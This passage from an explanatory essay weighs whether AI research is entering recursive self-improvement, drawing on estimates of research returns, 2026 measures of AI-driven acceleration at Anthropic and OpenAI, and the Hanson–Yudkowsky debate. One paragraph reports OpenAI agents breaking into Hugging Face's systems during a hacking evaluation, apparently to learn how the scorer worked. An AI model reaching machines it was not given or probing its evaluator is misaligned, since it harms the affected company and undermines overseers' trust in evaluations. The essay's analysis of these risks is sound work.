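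The example is simpler than reality. With φ at 0, an r of 1.2 requires a λ of 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. A more realistic pair, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, also gives r = 1.2, but each doubling then takes only about 7 per cent less time than the last. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and φ also affects how sharply it does.

The equation also treats a better mind as a larger number of minds. Yudkowsky had argued against this in 2013, ranking extra copies as the least valuable investment, larger or faster minds above them, and better-designed minds highest. A hundred people working for one year usually cannot match ten people working for ten years. If he is right, L should rise faster than A as AI improves, and an explosion could happen with r somewhat below 1. Researchers can allow for this by estimating how much a smarter model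 adds, but that contribution is the hardest part of the calculation to measure.

### Estimates of r

Economists can estimate r from a period of steady growth. According to the equation, the growth rate of A is θ · L^λ · A^(φ − 1). If that rate is constant, the growth of L must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of progress, which gives

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

Before 2025 the best-known evidence came from other industries. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find, and that keeping Moore's law going took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than people often assume. The number of researchers doubled about four times while transistor density doubled about twenty times, so r for chips was roughly 5. Ideas can therefore get harder to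 find while r stays far above 1. Better chips did not add to the supply of engineers, which is why the chip industry did not explode.

The range for AI software is wide. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that a software intelligence explosion is plausible, meaning a rapid speed-up that comes from AI improving algorithms and data, without new chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then modelled its size. They started with the jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and applied r until the software came close to the best that the hardware allows. They used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. On balance they thought it about 60 per cent likely that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent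 likely that it would fit in more than ten.

That range for r covers almost every view in the debate. In the example above, ten doublings would take 14 months if r is 3.6 and 122 years if r is 0.4. The two Forethought papers are also not independent, because both draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* acknowledges. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They found that estimates for image recognition, language models and programs that learn by trial and error all give r a substantial chance of being above 1. But they judged the data weak and the models misspecified, and thought the best way forward was to run experiments.

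In September 2026, Cunningham and eight co-authors, all economists, made the most careful attempt so far to estimate r, the return on research effort. Cunningham and Whitfill, who work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in a METR note (2026) that AI's abilities have grown rapidly for five years and that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration. The paper assumes that software efficiency and research effort are both tripling every year, so r is about 1. Research effort includes computing for experiments as well as people, so r is the return on everything a laboratory spends on research.

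An r of 1 is exactly the threshold between speeding up and slowing down, so a small error in this rough estimate could change the conclusion. The estimate also depends on which measure of software progress one accepts. Cunningham and colleagues list several. The right-hand column below shows each one divided by the same tripling of research effort, a calculation they make only for the third row.

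| Measure of software progress | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| First stage of training, models at the frontier | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is also uncertain. Company headcounts have grown two- to threefold a year, but they include people who do no research. The world's supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their research budgets. The formula also assumes steady growth, which may be ending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

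Cunningham and colleagues then asked how strong the loop is now, while AI does only part of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI's contribution is enough to speed up progress without growth in staff or hardware. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. If r is 1, a self-sustaining acceleration requires those 4.5 points to double the laboratory's research effort as well, which is about 15 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

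The paper estimates that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent per point since early 2025. This estimate relies on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate. A second method, based on the trade-off between smarter models and more copies of them, suggests that each point would add 5 to 10 per cent if AI labour made up a third of research spending, about the share that salaries took in one older estimate. Both results are below the 15 per cent per point needed for the loop to sustain itself, so on this evidence it does not yet do so.

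The conclusion is less certain than the agreement between the two methods suggests. If software efficiency is growing tenfold a year, the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, and an estimate of 9 per cent would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They call their calculation rough and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

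### When computing is the limit

Researchers usually have to test new ideas for training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a public model. If AI supplied unlimited labour but the number of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well extra thinking could replace experiments.

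The table shows how much this matters in a hypothetical laboratory where labour and experiments count equally at the start and only labour increases.

| How well labour replaces experiments | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| Moderately | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Poorly | 2 times | 2 times |

The rows use elasticities of substitution, the standard measure of how easily one input replaces another, of 2, 1 and 0.5. In the middle row, effort grows only as the square root of labour, so progress on fixed hardware could accelerate only if r for total effort exceeded 2. In the last row, no value of r would keep progress accelerating for long.

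In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test which row fits AI research. One version of their analysis indicated that labour replaces computing easily, which would leave a software explosion possible. Another, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models, indicated that labour is a poor substitute, which would rule it out. They could not tell from their data which version was right.

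Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's ability equals T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T, where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the model's ability, but raising A further adds nothing unless T also grows. They also suggest a less restrictive explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because laboratories kept buying more chips. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that suit small runs, as universities with small budgets already do.

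Yudkowsky had set this problem aside in 2013. His scenario assumes that an AI can make large gains with computing power it already has or can quickly rent, without a long, unavoidable delay. Much of his argument now depends on that assumption. Hanson's scenario doesn't require a software explosion, because his em economy grows by building more machines and running more workers on them.

Even with enough chips, more thinking may bring little improvement. In July 2026 METR published a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, then levelled off after spending a few thousand dollars. Human work cost more at the start, roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, but its gains did not run out so quickly. The agents' result resembles Yudkowsky's fizzle and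 is probably the closest anyone has come to drawing one of his return curves. But it comes from a single run on one task that people had already worked on extensively. A more informative test would measure how far the plateau moves with a better model.

Thinking in parallel has limits too, since some steps have to wait for others. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argued that such limits could delay an intelligence explosion even after AI has taken over research. Others think data is the scarce input. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering is mostly a one-time gain, though AI may help produce new training material.

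### Loops inside one laboratory and loops through the economy

The estimates above mostly concern a loop in which AI improves its own software. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a longer loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. In principle, this loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. It would depend on factories, power stations and paying customers, much like the speed-ups that Hanson had in mind. A single company can also run it by spending its own revenue, though the laboratories still rely mainly on investors.

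Sharing can have a similar effect. Suppose five laboratories publish their findings, and one improvement leads on average to 0.4 further improvements in the laboratory that made it and 0.2 in each of the other four. Alone, each laboratory would have a k of 0.4 and soon run out of improvements, but the group has a k of 1.2 and keeps accelerating. No laboratory could then gain much by keeping its discoveries secret, because the acceleration would depend on sharing.

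Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky ever stated a prediction about r, so the table below infers which results would favour each of them.

| Result | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| r well above 1 in one laboratory, with its computing power fixed | Yudkowsky. The laboratory could pull away without outside help. |
| Progress accelerates only when laboratories share findings or revenue buys more chips | Hanson. The gains would depend on many parties. |
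| r below 1, while output grows quickly because factories build more machines for AI workers | Hanson. This is close to his em economy. |
| r close to 1 for many doublings | Hanson, mildly. Yudkowsky thought a smooth course very unlikely. |
| r above 1 for coding and mathematics, but little gain in other work | Neither. Yudkowsky's AI must become powerful in the wider world, and Hanson's economy must speed up as a whole. |

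Cunningham and colleagues consider the last result more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every ability. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, so it might soon outdo people at tuning training code while remaining much weaker at choosing which new ideas to pursue. They also expect growth spurts. If model training has two parts that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one, it can at most double the overall efficiency. Observers could mistake the beginning of such a spurt for a foom.

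Laboratories could narrow the range without revealing their methods. The best experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, but it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice both. If doubling only the researchers brought nearly as much progress as doubling both, cheap AI labour could speed up research without more hardware, as Yudkowsky expected. If it brought almost none, faster progress would have to wait for more chips, which every laboratory buys from the same few suppliers.

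## AI-assisted research in 2025 and 2026 against the 2008 signs

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate the strength of the loop mostly from outside the companies. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much their own models help build the next ones, and in November METR published an outside examination of Anthropic's pace. The companies still own nearly all the underlying data. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

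The amount of a laboratory's work that AI does, the speed of the research and AI's ability to do research unaided are separate measurements. AI can do most of the work without making the laboratory much faster, and it can make the laboratory much faster while people still have to run it.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May at more than 80 per cent. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs itself. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude and considers the result conservative, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more,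 but their figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Human review then became the bottleneck, because engineers could not read code as fast as Claude produced it.

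Claude can write a large share of a researcher's code and still save them little time. Suppose coding takes up a third of a researcher's week and Claude does 80 per cent of it instantly. The researcher finishes the same work about 36 per cent faster, and no improvement in Claude's coding speed can raise that figure.

Anthropic's training-code task is closer to research. At every release, the company gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

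Anthropic says the size of these factors depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading them as savings on real training runs. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving on Gemini's training suggests how much smaller gains can be on code that experts have already tuned. Comparing the models is more useful, since they all start from the same code.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its own research and development. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's news report on the index, *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26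 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area measured.

Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. The index also counts tasks above a threshold, so a task that moves from just under AL4 to just over it adds its whole weight to the 26 per cent. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would be enough to raise the index steeply.

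In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a target of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first target, by its own measurements. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

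By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organisation by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. Before June the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This figure counts an eight-hour run as a full day even if the agent fails. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

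OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a classification that Epoch AI had designed because the standard American list of occupations is too broad to track AI research. It has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. Research code was the largest in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision takes fewer words than a program, so planning would look small even if agents did a fair amount of it. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

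A reader of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, objected more generally that any measure of AI's share of work leaves out how AI changes which work a company chooses to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, cutting one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have tried. Work like this raises AI's share of the total without speeding up the work people already did.

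### Whether the research goes faster

In the best-known experiment on speed, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. METR ran the experiment in 2025 with 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent. Nate Rush, a co-author of the study, told IBM that the study had not yet explained this gap.

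The slowdown finding is out of date, since 2026 models are far better at programming. But the mistaken belief still matters, because much of the evidence from inside the laboratories is people's estimates of their own speed.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, again assigning tasks at random (METR 2026). The returning developers took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new ones about 4 per cent less, but both estimates were compatible with no change. METR called the data an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. A growing number of developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and its time records were unreliable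 for some participants.

A trial of this kind may no longer be possible with the people who rely on AI most. Their refusal to take part suggests that AI helps them a great deal, but the evidence is weak because the developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

Anthropic has relied on surveys. In March 2026 it polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a similar survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. By October, staff who used the company's most capable unreleased model estimated a factor of about 12 in informal Slack polls. METR considered these answers very weak evidence as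 well.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that merging eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers have more than doubled their total output through coding agents alone. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed. A common economic model illustrates the argument by treating research output as dependent on code and on everything else researchers do. If code has a third of the weight, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output, even if nothing else changes. If each new line is only half as useful as an old one, the code has in effect grown fourfold and output rises by about 59 per cent. Kwa assumes that the new lines are as good as the old ones and no wordier, but Anthropic's caveat makes that assumption doubtful.

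### METR inside Anthropic

The most direct way to tell whether research has sped up is to measure how fast the resulting models improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

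METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view, and they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models.

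The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher one by adding these models. Someone who had seen only public models could have concluded that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not changed.

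METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic bought more computing power every year, but it had also done so before October 2025. According to Infobae, METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI's contribution explains about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. Other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

METR noted that the index favours tasks whose answers a computer can check, so progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, in which case part of the doubling is recovery from a slow start. But METR pointed out that some growth rates had recently risen again and that further automation could raise them more.

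Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, though he found it hard to say by how much.

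METR's numbers allow a rough answer to the Intel question for an AI laboratory. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the laboratory would run at 1.2 without AI, which is 40 per cent slower. In Yudkowsky's terms, k is then about 0.4. With the same 80 per cent share, METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 imply slowdowns of 18 and 53 per cent. These estimates depend on a guess about AI's share. They are too low if AI was already helping before October 2025, and too high if Anthropic could use the chips that now run its agents productively for other experiments. Even the lowest estimate is about three times the 6 per cent change Yudkowsky guessed for Intel's engineers.

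### Whether AI can do AI theory unaided

Yudkowsky expected the main jump to come when an AI understood AI as well as human researchers do. That understanding includes choosing which problems to work on and recognising when an approach has failed, as well as running experiments.

Anthropic has tested how well AI models choose the next step in research. Its staff searched records of Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. They showed various models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had made the better suggestion. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview, from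 April 2026.

Since Anthropic had picked moments when the human went wrong, it also tested 127 moments when the human had chosen well. There the models did better than the human only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers go wrong in one decision in ten, the two results imply that the model would improve on its researcher in about a quarter of all decisions, which would make it a useful adviser but a poor replacement. The 64 per cent shows a trend between models, but is little evidence of whether Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

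In a second test, Anthropic had Claude agents run a whole project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measures progress across the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

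People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, however, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a week. Still, the project is closer to Yudkowsky's scenario than the training-code task is, because the agents had to come up with their own ideas about how to train a model.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, provided an independent check in July. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who were best placed to judge the results, rejected both. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended in much the same way. Two cases are very few, and newer models have come out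 since. The original authors had no score to go by in judging the work, whereas Anthropic's agents did better when they had a score that showed whether they were succeeding.

OpenAI's records of real work fit this pattern. Its agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July, but over the last six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic staff likewise told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

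### The signs one at a time

Yudkowsky stated most of these signs in chapters 35 and 37 of the debate. The last is an inference from his question about Intel.

| Sign | Its place in the 2008 argument | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI understands AI theory as well as researchers do | Stated, as the point where the main jump would begin | Partly met |
| Researchers push AI fairly smoothly up to about average human ability | Stated, as partly counting against Yudkowsky | Met |
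| AI goes on smoothly past the best human minds and never explodes | Stated, as ruled out | Undecided |
| Self-improvement stops | Stated. He expected early stalls and ruled out one near the top of the human range | Not met |
| AI takes a large amount of computing power for itself | Stated, as one possible cause of a jump | Not met |
| Progress would collapse without the models | Inferred | Partly met |

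**AI theory.** Claude can design and run experiments on a problem that people have set, sometimes better than they do, but it does not yet choose problems well enough for the laboratories to leave the choice to it. The 2008 wording loosely treats understanding AI as a single ability. In practice the parts have arrived separately, with programming first, then running experiments, and judgement last. Yudkowsky did not describe what would happen while an AI had only some of the parts, and a factor of about 2 is the first measurement of that stage. Gradual arrival also makes a sudden jump somewhat less likely, since each part can speed up research as it comes.

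The clearest match is smooth progress up to human level. People built AI systems and improved them year after year, and the systems became useful across many tasks without rewriting themselves.

**Smooth progress beyond human level.** The ruled-out course starts once an AI has passed average human ability in general, and nobody can say whether that has happened. Mythos Preview is far better than a skilled person at speeding up training code, but Claude models do worse than researchers four times in five when the researchers are making a good decision. A list that puts each AI at one level can't describe this mix of abilities. The course also involves a mostly non-self-modifying AI that never understands its own workings, and it is unclear whether a model that writes most of its successor's code fits that description. The recent acceleration makes a smooth course a little less likely than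 it looked in 2025.

Anthropic reports no stall so far, with every ability it can measure following the same curve without a bend. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Single tasks can stall, as when agents levelled off while speeding up NanoGPT. But people are still supplying ideas, so the absence of a stall in 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped.

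**Computing power.** AI companies have bought enormous amounts of hardware, and OpenAI cites the growth in its computing power as one reason its researchers run more experiments. Yudkowsky's sign was an AI acquiring hardware on its own, and no AI is known to have done this to improve itself.

The event closest to this sign came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The incident shows that agents can reach machines nobody has given them, which Yudkowsky's scenario requires, but not that they used those machines to think faster. The sign's wording is loose in one respect, since Yudkowsky also allowed an AI to earn its hardware. A laboratory does something similar when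 it sells access to a model and spends the income on chips, but people make that decision, over years.

By the estimate above, Anthropic's progress would be about 40 per cent slower without the models. That is a large slowdown, but far from a collapse. Yudkowsky never defined the "tremendous" change he had in mind, so it is unclear from his wording whether 40 per cent is enough.

The closest thing to a trial withdrawal happened at OpenAI. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, its newest model, to research environments with higher security, because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models received 17.2 per cent more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss, so OpenAI's researchers evidently found other uses for the chips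 quickly. But these figures concern research on Astra more than research done with it, and they don't measure progress.

The estimate also doesn't show how much of the speed-up Anthropic would keep if its researchers switched to a rival's model. The three unreleased models are more relevant to a local takeoff, since they speed up work only at Anthropic while they remain private. METR examined only one company, so nobody outside can tell whether OpenAI and Google had equally good unreleased models at the time.

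### Whether the loop is closing

People who think AI is close to improving itself can point out that every measure is moving in that direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor, less than a year away. He listed forecasts that had been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster during 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not reporting on her own investigation, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. METR went less far in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*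 (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also argues that great new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, AI could drive research without ever having a great idea. This is close to Hanson's account of innovation as thousands of small insights. But Engelbart had a staff of 50, while in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. If agents in such numbers can produce useful small improvements, a single laboratory might supply for itself much of what Hanson thought only a crowd could.

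On the other view, AI is a very good tool and the laboratories are going through one of Hanson's storms, in which tools improve other tools quickly until the easy gains run out. People still choose the goals, judge the results and step in during most of the longer tasks. The most dramatic figures come from tasks with a score that a program can check. The NeurIPS questions had no such score, and the researchers who wrote them rejected what the agents produced. Anthropic has also run into the limit that Yudkowsky saw in Engelbart's tools, because the parts of the work that have not sped up now set the pace. Code review is delayed, and the company reports that its staff have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue.

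The tool-use reading explains the present well, but a closing loop would look much the same at this stage. In Yudkowsky's terms, the two differ only in the value of k and in whether it is rising. At a k of 0.4, AI multiplies what people achieve by about 1.7. At 0.6 the factor is 2.5, and at 0.8 it is 5. Equal increases in k bring larger and larger gains, though people would still be necessary at each of these values. A laboratory could therefore accurately describe its models as assistants until it was close to no longer needing people.

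Evidence that k is rising would have to come from several generations of models. One generation that doubles the pace could be a storm, but that would be a poor explanation for three in a row, each adding more than the last after an allowance for new staff and chips. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace within weeks, and METR's method could supply the comparison if Anthropic let METR repeat the work. Tests of the models themselves may help less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, even in public models.

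## Speed, economic growth and time to react

METR dated the speed-up in Anthropic's research from October 2025 and published its assessment thirteen months later. Outsiders can tolerate a delay that long if AI's ability doubles every year, but not if it doubles every week. Suppose a government needs three months to respond to a warning. In that time, an AI whose ability doubles yearly improves by about 19 per cent, one whose ability doubles monthly improves eightfold, and one whose ability doubles weekly improves about 8,000-fold. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people would get a warning early enough to use it.

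### Prompt and delayed explosions

In chapter 37 of Hanson and Yudkowsky (pp. 284–285), Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can count on having time to react. His example was plutonium that doubles its output every tenth of a second, and so increases it a thousandfold in one second. Fermi's pile had the same k, but he could watch it for 28 minutes. An observer who knew only k could not tell which of the two reactions was under way.

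If Yudkowsky is right, the absence of dramatic events is only weak evidence of safety, because a system just below the threshold would not cause any either. Fermi did have a warning, though, because he measured his nuclear pile as it grew and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. The example is therefore most worrying for people who have no way to take such measurements, or who do not know that anyone is building a pile.

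The length of each round matters as much for AI. In 2026 a laboratory still needs months to train a new model, so a runaway that began now would probably start slowly, like Fermi's pile. It could start much faster if an AI found large improvements that needed no new training run.

Hanson's view implies that the warning would appear in economic statistics. He expected a worldwide shift to faster growth that takes a few years to set in, and an economy can't go from growing by 3 per cent a year to doubling every month without passing through annual growth of 10, 50 and 100 per cent. This sign is an inference, since he did not call these figures an alarm. People would still have little time to act once the fast stage arrived, because an economy that doubles monthly grows eightfold during a three-month response.

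### Testing theories on nearby cases

On the day Yudkowsky published his list of permitted courses, Hanson wrote about how to test claims of this sort (chapter 36, pp. 270–272). Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, could forecast the distant future. He told them that they could, but that distant forecasts were the wrong way to test the markets, because a fair test needs many similar forecasts that come due soon and other methods to compare them with. He thought the same about theories. For example, someone who explains the empty regions of distant space with a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby before trusting the explanation.

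Hanson did not mention foom in the post, but he clearly implied that a theory of recursive self-improvement should first explain something about firms, tools or existing software.

Yudkowsky asked which ideas testable before humans existed would have predicted human intelligence. Hanson replied that this was hard to say, and that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This is a significant concession, since the rise of humans was Yudkowsky's main precedent. Hanson's rule protects people against bad theories, but it may also leave them unprepared for something new.

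Yudkowsky gave a longer answer the next day in chapter 38 (pp. 287–294). He said he tested his ideas on history where he could, for example by asking whether evolution had met diminishing returns on brain size. But several theories can fit the same history, he said. Moore's law might describe how chips improve with time, with exponentially growing investment, or with the amount of thinking that engineers do. All three fit the record, but they give very different forecasts for engineers who run on the latest chips.

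He found the same fault in an economic theory of where ideas come from. It treats each new idea as a combination of old ones, so that N ideas taken three at a time give

N! / (3! · (N − 3)!)

possible new ones. A hundred ideas give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. The theory then uses only the conclusion that ideas outnumber the people available to explore them. Any other theory with that feature would fit the data equally well, so the fit does not confirm the formula.

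A theory that passes a nearby test can also fail when people apply it. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated how much computing power a human brain uses and estimated when computers would match it. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec expected AI by about 2008, but it had not arrived by then, even though computers were more powerful than he had predicted.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was concluding that economics was useless as a source of ideas, or only that his own ideas were just as good. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson should hold his own abstractions to the same standard. Both had a point. Failing a test under familiar conditions is a good reason to drop a theory, but a theory that passes may still fail when conditions change.

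Keller Scholl and Hanson (2020) later tested a related claim, that automation was about to transform work, in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*. They examined expert ratings of how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. The features of a job that predicted automation did not change over those twenty years, and increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. The result supports Hanson's expectation of gradual change, but the data end before companies began using large language models.

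### An alarm that everyone can hear

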